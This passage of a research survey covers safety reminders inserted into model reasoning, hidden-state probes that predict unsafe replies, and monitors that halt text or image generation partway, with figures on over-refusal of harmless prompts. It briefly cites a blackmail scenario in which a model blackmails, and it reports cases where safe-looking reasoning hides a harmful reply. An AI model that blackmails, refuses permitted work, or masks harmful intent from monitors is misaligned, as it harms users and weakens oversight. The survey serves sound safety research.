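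For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they compared the timed reminder with reminders that are always present in the prompt, the reasoning or the answer.

| Reminder | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always in the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always in the reasoning | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
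| Always in the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| Timed by entropy | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

The timed reminder is clearly better than one in the prompt. Compared with a reminder that is always in the reasoning, it preserves more accuracy and causes fewer refusals of harmless prompts, but allows more harmful replies. It may have these advantages only because it appears less often. To show that the timing matters, the researchers would need to compare it with the same number of reminders inserted at random points. When they allowed up to four reminders per reply, the share of safe replies rose to 97.0% and refusals of harmless prompts rose to 24.4%.

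Inserted text may have less effect in other situations. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns, or that suggested alternatives. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other reasoning chains had almost no effect on average. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated at that point worked much better, and some eliminated the blackmail. A standard reminder may fit poorly with what the model has just written, and so have no effect or only a brief one.

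### The cost in over-refusal

Ri and colleagues used the same prompts to compare three interventions during reasoning. The first places a fixed reminder at the start of the reasoning, and the second is a version of SafeRemind. The third prompts the model every 32 tokens to classify its text as harmful or harmless, and regenerates the latest passage if the label is "harmful". Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, then the share of harmless prompts refused.

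| Model | No intervention | Reminder at the start | SafeRemind | Periodic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 80.8% / 11.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 32.5% / 44.9% | 38.0% / 43.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 32.7% / 70.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 21.3% / 49.2% | 29.8% / 42.7% |

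Whenever attack success decreased, refusals of harmless prompts increased. Over-refusal rates are high partly because Ri and colleagues chose harmless prompts that tend to be wrongly refused, so ordinary users would see fewer such refusals. SafeRemind also helped much less on Qwen3-8B than it had on the DeepSeek model in Kim and colleagues' tests. The two tests used different prompts, and Ri and colleagues triggered the reminder when entropy dropped suddenly instead of using a fixed threshold.

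Ri and colleagues conclude that the interventions mostly make models refuse more, without improving the balance between safety and helpfulness. The effect varied by model. With a reminder at the start, Olmo-3-7B-Think refused 40 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 28 points more of the harmless ones, so its refusals became somewhat more selective. Phi-4-Reasoning refused 15 points more of the harmful prompts and 33 points more of the harmless ones, which left it refusing harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

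Training the models did not avoid the tradeoff between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own safe reasoning, reduced attack success on Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1, which uses 1,000 examples of safety reasoning from an outside source, lowered refusals of harmless prompts on GPT-OSS-20B from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised attack success from 26.5% to 71.7%, probably because imitating the examples weakened the model's earlier safety training.

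The reminders also rarely led to more deliberation. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, all three interventions during reasoning produced over 60% fewer swings and over 60% fewer swings that changed the outcome. The models seem to continue a cautious opening much as they continue a harmful one, which would explain why a reminder can prevent a harmful answer but also make a model refuse a harmless request.

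## Reading the outcome from hidden states before it is written

Resampling can show directly whether an outcome is settled, but it takes dozens of extra generations at every point. A probe needs far less computation because it uses hidden states that the model computes anyway, and it can detect information that has not yet appeared in the text. However, a probe only measures whether the outcome can be read from the hidden states. To find out whether it is settled, researchers have to intervene, for example by forcing an early answer or altering the hidden states.

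### How a linear probe works

Researchers first run the model on many prompts and save the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token. They label each state with what happened later, for example 1 if the model refused and 0 if it complied. A linear probe turns the state into a probability:

probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The product w · h multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it.

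A hidden state often has 4,096 numbers. With only 100 examples, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new prompts counts. Even that accuracy can mislead. If every refusal in the data follows a harmful prompt and every compliant reply follows a harmless one, a probe that only recognises harmful subjects will seem to predict refusals. To guard against such errors, *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compares the probe with a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt, trains the probe on shuffled labels to measure how well it does by chance, tests it among similar prompts, and chooses the layer without using the test data.

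A probe that passes these checks shows that a simple formula can extract the information, but the model may not use it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites work in which probes extracted the right answer while the model was generating a wrong one. As with the first-token probe of Ri and colleagues, a good score also does not show whether a particular reply could still turn out differently.

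### Predicting unsafe replies from the reasoning

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning predicts how it will answer a harmful request. They used five models that had become less safe when their developers trained them to reason. The text of the reasoning often predicted the answer poorly. In one example, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave harmful instructions.

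They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer from there. An automatic judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe. For the model s1.1-7B, 313 harmful prompts produced 10,263 labelled examples. The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the end of the latest sentence, reduced to 50 principal components. Chan and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines precision P (the share of replies predicted to be safe that were safe) with recall R (the share of safe replies that the method found):

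F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 as a percentage for reasoning of up to 500 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano received instructions but no training examples. The harmfulness classifier judged whether the reasoning itself was harmful, and the trained text classifier learned to predict the label from the words.

| Model and prompts | Probe | GPT-4.1-nano | Harmfulness classifier | Trained text classifier |
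|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongREJECT | 69.1 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 43.6 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 31.9 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 73.7 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 65.0 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongREJECT | 54.8 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 30.2 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongREJECT | 75.1 | 51.6 | 66.2 | 42.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongREJECT | 56.3 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 26.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, StrongREJECT | 58.0 | 37.7 | 52.2 | 43.6 |

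The probe has the highest F1 in every row, but F1 depends on the threshold each method uses to separate safe from unsafe. By area under the precision–recall curve, which does not depend on that threshold, the probe clearly leads for only two of the five models, s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a harmfulness classifier applied to each paragraph scored 61.1 and the probe 54.2. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and s1.1-14B, the best text classifier and the probe were about level.

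Seven computer science students also made predictions for 60 examples. Those who first saw 100 labelled examples reached an F1 of 52, and the others reached 57. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, did better than either group. The students' accuracy was 76% to 78%, but up to 75% of the examples in these datasets were unsafe, so always guessing "unsafe" could have been nearly as accurate. Some students relied on the length of the reasoning or on words such as "illegal", which were poor clues.

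Chan and colleagues tested early prediction by letting s1.1-7B reason for up to 4,000 tokens, or about 239 sentences. Probes predicted the safety of a reply 50 sentences later with an F1 of 35 to 40 after at most five sentences of reasoning, and about 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences. A probe trained on complete chains did better than probes trained specifically for early prediction. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end.

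Chan and colleagues suggest that the model's stance may be largely determined early. But the F1 is already 50 before any reasoning, compared with about 27 for random guessing, so much of the signal comes from the prompt, and the prompt does not settle every reply. The general probe may also have done better because it had more training data, since it could learn from every sentence of every chain.

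*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that reads only the prompt. It still worked when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, but it would miss a request whose harmful purpose emerges only after several steps of deduction.

### Using the whole path

A single probe reading can be unreliable because hidden states change a lot from one token to the next. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) applied probes to every reasoning token in seven models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the readings moved by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens and often swung from one extreme to the other.

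To steady the signal, they had the probe keep a running maximum. The probe first converts each hidden state into a list of features, and for each feature it retains the highest value so far:

feature at token t = largest value of that feature from token 1 to token t

The final prediction can still go up or down, because high values of some features count as evidence of safety. Taking the maximum of each feature over all states so far raised the average AUROC for predicting harmful replies from 0.72 to 0.925 across seven models and four kinds of training data. Taking the average instead gave 0.913, so using more than one token mattered much more than the choice between maximum and average. These scores are not directly comparable with Chan and colleagues' results, because the main test set, WildGuardMix, also contains harmless prompts, and recognising those makes the task easier.

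Chrabąszcz and colleagues treated the sequence of predictions as a trajectory and trained a trajectory classifier on features such as its average, trend, volatility and final value. In the 34 comparisons where the ordinary probe had an AUROC below 0.70, the trajectory classifier's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.217. Some of these probes were reversed, with an AUROC below 0.5. On one dataset, the probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 0.307, and swapping its two labels would raise this to 0.693. The trajectory classifier reached 0.802, so only part of its gain required information about the trajectory.

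Between 3% and 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset, combined safe-looking reasoning with a harmful reply. When reasoning and reply disagreed, the ordinary probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate. The trajectory classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the groups were too small for the difference to be significant. Reading hidden states therefore has a much weaker advantage over reading the text in these cases, where that advantage would be most useful.

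Probes can also fail when the prompt format changes. Mendi and Bent found that a probe trained on three-line conversations did no better than chance on full ones, although a probe trained on full conversations worked. The hidden states still carried the information, but along a different direction.

### Signals that change just before the reply

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise refusals and applied it to every token of the prompt and reasoning. In several models that often comply with harmful requests, the refusal score rose, levelled off at about the same height as in safer models, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are the fixed marker that closes the reasoning. If these models' stance had been fixed early, the score should have stayed stable for the rest of the reasoning. In safer models such as Qwen3-Thinking,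 the score showed little or no drop.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models recognise the harm and are inclined to refuse until the last moment. The probe cannot establish that the models are inclined to refuse. It was trained on refusals of harmful requests and compliance in ordinary conversations, so a high score may only mean that the reasoning concerns a harmful subject. The hidden states used for training also came from the final token of each example, so readings from the middle of the reasoning are less certain.

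Yin and colleagues got better evidence by cutting the reasoning short and forcing the models to answer. The drop was then smaller, and the models refused more often. Some requests must therefore have led to refusal after an early stop but compliance after the full reasoning. For those requests, refusal was readable and the most likely answer at the cut, but it was not settled.

Yin and colleagues also used the size of the drop to select training data. From 40,000 safety examples, they chose the 700 with the largest drops and trained two distilled DeepSeek models on them. Attack success on a set of direct harmful requests fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in the 8B model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the 7B model. Training on all 40,000 reduced it to 2.5% and 1.0%, respectively. They did not compare these results with those from 700 randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

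Mendi and Bent found that probe performance rose even later for a decision unrelated to harm. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Probes at 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as a classifier given only the words of the conversation (0.63). At the end of the reasoning, the probe AUROC was 0.976.

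This jump may mean that the decision formed in the last quarter of the reasoning, or that the model wrote it down there, in which case the probe could be reading the text. The words-only classifier was not given the reasoning, so comparing it with the probe cannot show which explanation is right. The result also comes from only 196 examples and four points in the reasoning. Still, it shows that a probe can fail up to the 75% mark and then work almost perfectly.

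The kind of contribution the conversation needed was readable much earlier. Before any reasoning, a probe picked the right one of five kinds 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy had fallen to 34%. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to decide without reasoning, its decision was readable from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. The timing therefore depends on both the task and how the model learned to make the decision.

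### When an answer stops changing

For questions with a few possible answers, researchers can measure the model's preference without a probe. At each token, Zhang and colleagues calculate the probability that the model would continue with one of several phrases meaning "yes" or one meaning "no". The difference between the logarithms gives a score:

δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

A positive δ favours yes, and a δ of 2 means that yes has 88% of the probability shared by the two answers. They then define three quantities:

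- Answer onset is the first token at which a program can read the answer from the text.
- Commitment time is the first token before onset at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and the preference never switches again before onset.
- Lead is the number of tokens from commitment time to answer onset.

Suppose δ is 0.5, 2.3, −0.4, 1.2, 2.6 and 3.0 at the first six tokens, and "yes" appears at the seventh. δ exceeds 2 at the second token, but the preference switches to "no" at the third. The commitment time is therefore the fifth token, and the lead is two tokens, from the fifth to the seventh.

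Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on short problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, with the verdict on the last of five lines. In three versions of this task, the answer appeared after 41 to 54 tokens on average, and the model's preference stabilised an average of 17 to 20 tokens earlier. When the model had to compare two sums, its preference stabilised almost immediately, 31 tokens before an answer that appeared after about 37. In a stricter replication, in which the program could read every answer, these leads were shorter but still positive.

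Commitment time can only be determined afterwards, because it depends on whether the preference switches later. A rule applied during generation that stops as soon as δ is high would have stopped at the second token in the example, when the preference was about to change. Zhang and colleagues found that such simple rules can stop too early, but that rules calibrated on earlier examples worked in their controlled tasks.

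Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used early exit to study longer reasoning. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, closed it, and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". If p is the probability of the model's preferred next token at that point, the gain from sentence i is

gain = p after sentence i − p after sentence i − 1

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain in confidence. Every chain has one, even if confidence rises almost evenly, so a boundary alone is not evidence of a sudden change. The size of the gain is better evidence, and in gpt-oss-20b the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its values with no reasoning and with full reasoning.

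The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the questions. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning and questions where reasoning raised its confidence only a little. The results therefore apply to questions where reasoning clearly helped, which are more likely to show a large jump.

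They also tested whether the text after the boundary matters. They changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems by up to five and had the model answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it stayed the same in 95%. Changing half of the numbers instead lowered these rates to 27% and 72%.

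So more than a quarter of the answers could still change after the boundary if the later text contained enough errors, although ordinary reasoning would rarely have changed them.

Calculating the boundary requires the model to give an extra answer after every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise from the hidden states when the model had reached its final answer. Stopping at that signal could save a median of 55% of the reasoning in the best cases, which were Gemma on mathematics and Qwen3-14B on one other set of questions. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, it could save 35%. However, for Gemma on mathematics, the probe fired before the boundary in 16% of chains and never fired in 25%.

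Waiting for a more consistent signal before stopping preserved more accuracy but saved fewer tokens. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, stopping at the first positive reading kept 89% of the full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five positive readings in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. On logic puzzles, stopping early lowered accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of the tokens, so a probe trained on mathematics may work poorly on other tasks.

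A model can settle early on a wrong answer. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about pictures. They calculated which option the model preferred after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint and stayed ahead at every later checkpoint. Averaged over all the errors, the right option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began, with a probability of 0.285 against 0.268, but slightly behind after a quarter of it.

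The other two thirds of the errors settled after the midpoint. Without the same figure for correct answers, we can't tell whether early settling is a sign of error or just as common when the model is right. After the reasoning was complete, Pan and colleagues left the text unchanged and redirected some of the model's attention from its own reasoning to relevant parts of the picture. This corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of right answers wrong.

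### What forcing an answer can change

Early exit interrupts the model, and Mendi and Bent show that the interruption itself can change the model's decision. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, it chose to speak at almost every moment, including 99% of those at which it should have stayed silent. Cutting the reasoning short also changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. These changes therefore don't show that the missing reasoning was important, since disrupting the usual format was enough to push the model towards speaking.

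Replacing filler with the original first half of the reasoning brought decisions closer to those made with the full reasoning, so the first half had some influence. A test that compared only complete and shortened reasoning would have overstated this influence. Safety tests could have the same problem, since a model that refuses after an interruption may be reacting partly to the interruption.

Early exit comes closer than a probe to testing whether an answer is settled, because it makes the model produce an answer. If that answer stays the same at every later cutoff point, the remaining text is probably not changing it. Only resampling the rest of the reasoning can confirm that the answer is settled.

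### Altering the hidden states

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information that a probe detects by removing that information and checking whether the output changes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for answers to reasoning questions in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They first estimated how probable the correct answer already was using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output calculation to a hidden state from an earlier layer. By this measure, the hidden states and the text agreed on whether the model had reached the answer at only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the text continued but the probability hardly changed.

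They then took the direction d that raises the score of the correct answer and reduced its presence in the hidden state:

new state = h − α × (h · d) × d

Setting α to 1 removes the component along d. Larger values reverse it, so an α of 3 leaves a component twice the original size in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues tried values of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the strongest effect. In the most sensitive case, a distilled 32B DeepSeek model on a planning task, 55% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

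That case included only 20 questions, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The effect was also largest in the late layers, where removing the direction lowers the answer's score almost directly. The experiment shows that this component matters for producing the answer, but not that the answer was fixed when the logit lens first detected it.

Their tests on the text are more informative about timing. When they replaced the text of steps after the model appeared to have committed to an answer, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Cutting the reasoning at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. Part of that advantage probably comes from how they chose the steps, because they measured commitment by the probability of the correct answer.

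Yin and colleagues applied ablation to refusals by switching off attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens. A small share of heads strongly lowered the refusal score at the marker that closes the reasoning, and switching off the 3% with the strongest effect reduced attack success to below 10%. This is much better evidence that these heads help prevent refusals than the probe's reading was, because the replies changed. But the heads were off throughout the generation, so the test shows which parts of the network matter but not how late a correction would still work. Yin and colleagues also warn that switching off heads can damage other abilities and, if taken too far, make the text incoherent.

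Zhang and colleagues could shift δ slightly by altering hidden states, but this rarely changed which answer was ahead and did not reliably change the final answer. As with late corrections to images, this failure does not prove that the outcome was irreversible.

### Factual answers and harmful replies

Most of the evidence on commitment comes from questions with a short answer that a program can check. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used the same method to predict both mathematical errors and harmful replies. Predictions of mathematical errors were almost as good after 5% of the reasoning as after all of it, while predictions of harmful replies kept improving as the reasoning continued. The most useful features for predicting harmful replies described where the trajectory ended up, and those for mathematical errors described how much it fluctuated.

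The early result for mathematics may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than errors that were already settled. Ordinary probes predicted the errors with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.76 on the harder of the two benchmarks, and a probe could reach that level by detecting difficult problems, which the model might still solve on another attempt.

Harmful replies also have no natural equivalent of δ. A program can list the phrases that mean "yes", but not every way of giving dangerous advice. Comparing the probabilities of typical opening words would measure the choice between refusing and complying, but a reply can open with a warning and still give harmful instructions. Chan and colleagues therefore had to generate a full reply after each cut and have a classifier judge it, which takes more computation and adds the classifier's errors.

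Further reasoning can also matter more for refusals than for factual answers. Scalena and colleagues found that reasoning past the commitment boundary rarely changed a factual answer, but in Yin and colleagues' poorly aligned models, further reasoning turned some refusals into compliance. In those models, forecasting the outcome by early exit would have misclassified some harmful replies as refusals.

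The number of possible outcomes does not explain these differences, because even two-way choices are settled at different times. Mendi and Bent could hardly predict whether a model would choose to speak until the last quarter of the reasoning, while Zhang and colleagues' model settled its comparison of two sums within a few tokens. A model can finish comparing sums as soon as it has read the numbers, but deciding whether to speak requires weighing several considerations. Refusals may include both kinds of decision, with the model settling blatantly harmful requests almost at once and leaving ambiguous ones open until late in the reasoning.

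## Monitors that stop a generation partway

Corrections tend to work less well later in a generation, but an operator can stop the generation and discard the output at any step. A monitor that only stops generations can therefore wait for clearer evidence than a method that has to correct them.

A delay in stopping matters more for streamed text than for images. A user normally sees nothing of a picture until the model has finished it, so stopping at step 15 of 50 saves computation but protects the user no better than discarding the finished picture. When a reply streams, the user can read every token that appears before the stop.

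### What image monitors read

In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) read the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50. The prediction depends on the prompt as well as on the latent, so it carries information about what the prompt adds to the picture. They trained a small neural network, IGD, on the predicted noise from 1,400 prompts in seven unsafe categories and 1,400 ordinary photo captions. IGD correctly classified 91.0% of new prompts when the unsafe ones were plainly worded. With sexual prompts that attack methods had disguised, it classified 93.9% correctly. But to catch 95% of the plainly worded unsafe prompts, it would have had to stop 26% of the harmless ones.

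Later steps did not make IGD more accurate. Its accuracy fell to 80.8% with the noise predicted at step 15, then recovered to 90.3% at step 50. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so the dip doesn't mean the outcome became undecided again. The noise predicted in the middle of the run may reflect more of the details that differ between individual pictures.

A monitor needs a well-placed threshold as well as a good score. A variant of IGD with three layers instead of five had a slightly higher AUROC (0.965 against 0.955), but its accuracy was 50.2%, no better than guessing. It ranked the prompts well, but nearly all of them must have fallen on the same side of the threshold.

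A detector like IGD works only with the model it was built for, because latents differ in size and format from one image model to another. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, get around this by turning each model's latents into rough pictures that a single classifier can examine. The conversion is linear:

rough picture = W × latent + b

Each image model has its own matrix W and constant b, and 100 pairs of latents and pictures are enough to fit them. FlowGuard then filters out the high frequencies, which are mostly noise at this stage. Its classifier was trained first on nearly finished pictures and then on noisier ones.

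FlowGuard's labels describe the finished picture, not the prompt. At step 20 of 50, its F1 was 0.86 to 0.90 on the five image models used in training and 0.74 to 0.88 on four others. It missed about a third of the unsafe pictures from two of those four, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it also flagged between 8% and 28% of the safe pictures, depending on the model. The test was hard because the safe pictures also came from prompts on toxic subjects. In a separate comparison of training methods, FlowGuard's F1 rose from about 0.75 early in generation to 0.95 at the end.

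FlowGuard examines the noisy latent itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, examine the model's estimate of the finished latent instead. Their five image models predict a direction of travel v from noise to picture, which gives

estimate = current latent + (1 − t) × v

where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished latent. The model has already computed v, so the estimate costs almost nothing, although the classifier that reads it takes some time.

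InGuard runs this check after 4 of 9 steps in Z-Image-Turbo, 5 of 10 in three other models and 9 of 20 in the fifth. Its F1 was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower than a classifier's on the finished picture. Stopping at the check avoids 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps, but the researchers did not measure the time saved. A nine-step generator leaves little opportunity for a correction, but it can still be checked and stopped about halfway.

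The check is the last of three safeguards in InGuard. Before generation starts, a classifier blocks the most dangerous prompts, and another component edits the encoding of less dangerous ones. With all three safeguards, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ended safely, compared with 44% to 57% without protection. A conventional filter on prompts and finished pictures did almost as well, at 97.0% to 98.8%, but it blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of harmless requests, while InGuard blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5% of them. The comparison does not measure how much of the difference came from checking partway through.

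### Comparing activations with and without the prompt

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, take their signal from guidance, which already runs the network with and without the prompt at every step. Their detector, CSTI, reads the activations (the numbers the network computes) at one middle layer in both runs and subtracts them:

gap = activations with the prompt − activations without it

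The latent and its noise are the same in both runs, so the gap shows what the prompt changes.

A layer has many channels, each with a value at every location in the picture. CSTI reduces each channel to two numbers, the mean of the gap over all locations and its root mean square (RMS):

RMS = √(sum of squared gaps / number of locations)

If the gap in one channel is +2 in half of the picture and −2 in the other half, the mean is 0, which hides the change, but the RMS is 2. If the gap is +2 everywhere, the RMS is still 2, and only the mean distinguishes the two cases. CSTI caught 94.5% of unsafe prompts at a false-positive rate of 5% when it used both numbers, compared with 85.9% using the mean alone and 82.6% using the RMS alone.

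CSTI records these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 of a 50-step run and joins them into one list. It reduces the list to 128 components, and a logistic regression turns these into a risk score. Each image model needs one detector for nudity and another for violence. Li and colleagues trained each detector on only 144 examples of its concept and 256 harmless ones, with no attack prompts. The program checks the score once, after step 15. If the request passes, generation continues exactly as it would have without the monitor.

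To set the threshold, they scored another 200 harmless prompts. For each new request, CSTI calculates

rank = (1 + number of those prompts with an equal or higher score) / 201

and stops the generation if the rank is at most 0.075. In practice, this means that no more than 14 of the 200 harmless prompts scored as high. If new harmless requests resemble those 200, the rule should stop at most 7.5% of them on average.

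Li and colleagues tested CSTI on five image models, with six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts. To compare detectors fairly, they set each detector's threshold so that it stopped 5% of 300 further harmless prompts. The last column of the table shows the results under the standard calibration rule instead.

| Steps read | Unsafe prompts caught at 5% false positives | Harmless prompts stopped under standard calibration |
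|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.4% of nudity, 85.2% of violence | 15.9% |
| 15 | 92.2% overall | 10.4% |
| 5, 10 and 15 | 94.5% overall | 4.2% |

Most of the signal is therefore present a tenth of the way through the run. Reading three steps instead of one catches more unsafe prompts, but the larger benefit is fewer false positives under the standard rule.

The last column also shows a calibration problem. Each detector had its own threshold, so all three should have stopped about 7.5% of harmless prompts or fewer. With 200 prompts for calibration and 300 for testing, a rate of 15.9% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two sets of harmless prompts probably differed in some way that affected the single-step detectors more. The 4.2% rate may therefore not hold on another service, and an operator would need to measure the rate on its own harmless requests.

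At 5% false positives, CSTI's average ranged from 92.4% to 95.8% across the five image models, and IGD's from 75.9% to 90.8%. None of three detectors that examined only the prompt averaged more than 43%. But those three were existing tools not trained on the same examples, so the gap does not show that detection requires denoising. *InGuard* describes a prompt classifier that uses the image model's encoding of the text. The classifier assigned the right level of pornographic risk to 93% to 94% of prompts before any denoising. The tests are not directly comparable, but much of the information CSTI uses at step 5 may already be available at step 0. Training CSTI's logistic regression on the text encoding would help test this.

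### Unsafe prompts and unsafe pictures

CSTI's labels describe prompts, so a prompt from one of the unsafe collections counts as unsafe even if the picture would have been harmless. Li and colleagues intend this, since they want to stop attacks whether or not the attacks would succeed.

The difference is large for some collections. *InGuard* generated pictures from three of the same collections with Z-Image-Turbo, a faster relative of the Z-Image model used to test CSTI.

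| Prompt collection | Prompts CSTI caught, Z-Image | Pornographic pictures, Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| I2P | 96.3% | 16.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 92.9% | 11.2% |

The columns come from different models, and pornography is a narrower category than nudity, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, many of the prompts that CSTI catches would probably not have produced an unwanted picture.

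CSTI's results therefore show that an unsafe request can be detected by step 5, but they don't show that an unsafe picture is settled by then. Testing that would require regenerating the flagged pictures from step 5. The same limit applies to IGD, which was also trained on prompt labels. FlowGuard comes closer to testing whether the picture is settled because it predicts the finished picture, but each of its labels records the outcome of only one run.

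Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones are a harder test than ordinary captions. Li and colleagues adapted CSTI with 200 examples similar to these prompts, then tested it on 1,600 of them. CSTI stopped 5.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while a simple text classifier stopped 38.4%. They do not report how many unsafe prompts the adapted detectors still caught, so the detectors may have achieved these low false-positive rates by missing more unsafe prompts.

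### Errors and savings in 10,000 requests

Stopping after step 15 cut the time for a stopped request by 61% to 72%, depending on the image model. The time saved across a whole service depends on how many requests it stops. Suppose a service using CSTI at a 5% false-positive rate receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe.

- It catches 94 or 95 of the unsafe requests and misses five or six.
- It stops 495 of the 9,900 harmless requests.
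- It saves 61% to 72% of the time on about 590 requests, which is about 4% of the total.

Only about 16% of the stopped requests are unsafe. The general formula for this share is

share unsafe = u × c / (u × c + (1 − u) × f)

where u is the proportion of all requests that are unsafe, c the proportion of those that the monitor catches, and f the false-positive rate. If half of all requests were unsafe, as in many test sets, the share would be 95%. If one in a thousand were, it would be 2%.

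Most of the 4% saving also comes from stopping harmless requests that the service should have completed. Stopping the unsafe ones saves only 0.6% to 0.7% of total computing time. If every user whose request was wrongly stopped reworded it and succeeded on the second attempt, the extra pictures would add about 5% to computing time, and the service would use slightly more than with no monitor. A filter on finished pictures with the same error rates would cause the same repeat requests, so the early stop still saves about 4% compared with that filter.

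Deciding after step 5 would avoid about 90% of the steps in each stopped generation, which would raise the total saving in computing time by one percentage point, to roughly 5%. At the same false-positive rate, however, the monitor would catch about 87 of every 100 unsafe requests instead of 94 or 95. The extra saving seems too small to justify missing about eight more unsafe requests. It matters more to a service under heavy attack, where a much larger share of requests is unsafe.

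The false-positive rate affects users more than the stopping step does. With thresholds from standard calibration, a monitor that read only step 5 would stop about 1,570 harmless requests, while one that read all three steps would stop about 420.

### Monitoring a reply token by token

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that scores each token as a language model writes it. The researchers trained it on 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies with a label for every token. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. A program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful, and left words such as "of" unmarked. This method is crude because it gives an innocent noun in a harmful sentence the same label as a harmful one. The researchers chose it because two more sophisticated methods gave worse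 labels.

The monitor is itself a small language model that sees the prompt and the reply so far. During training it has a second output, which judges the whole reply once it is complete. An extra penalty keeps the two kinds of judgement consistent:

penalty = −ln(1 − r + r × m)

Here r is the probability that the whole reply is harmful, and m is the highest harm score of any single token. If r is 0.9, the penalty is 1.27 when m is 0.2 and 0.09 when m is 0.9. Training therefore pushes the monitor to give a high harm score to at least one token in any reply it rates as harmful. It also gives the early scores some information about how such replies usually continue. After training, the monitor uses only the token scores.

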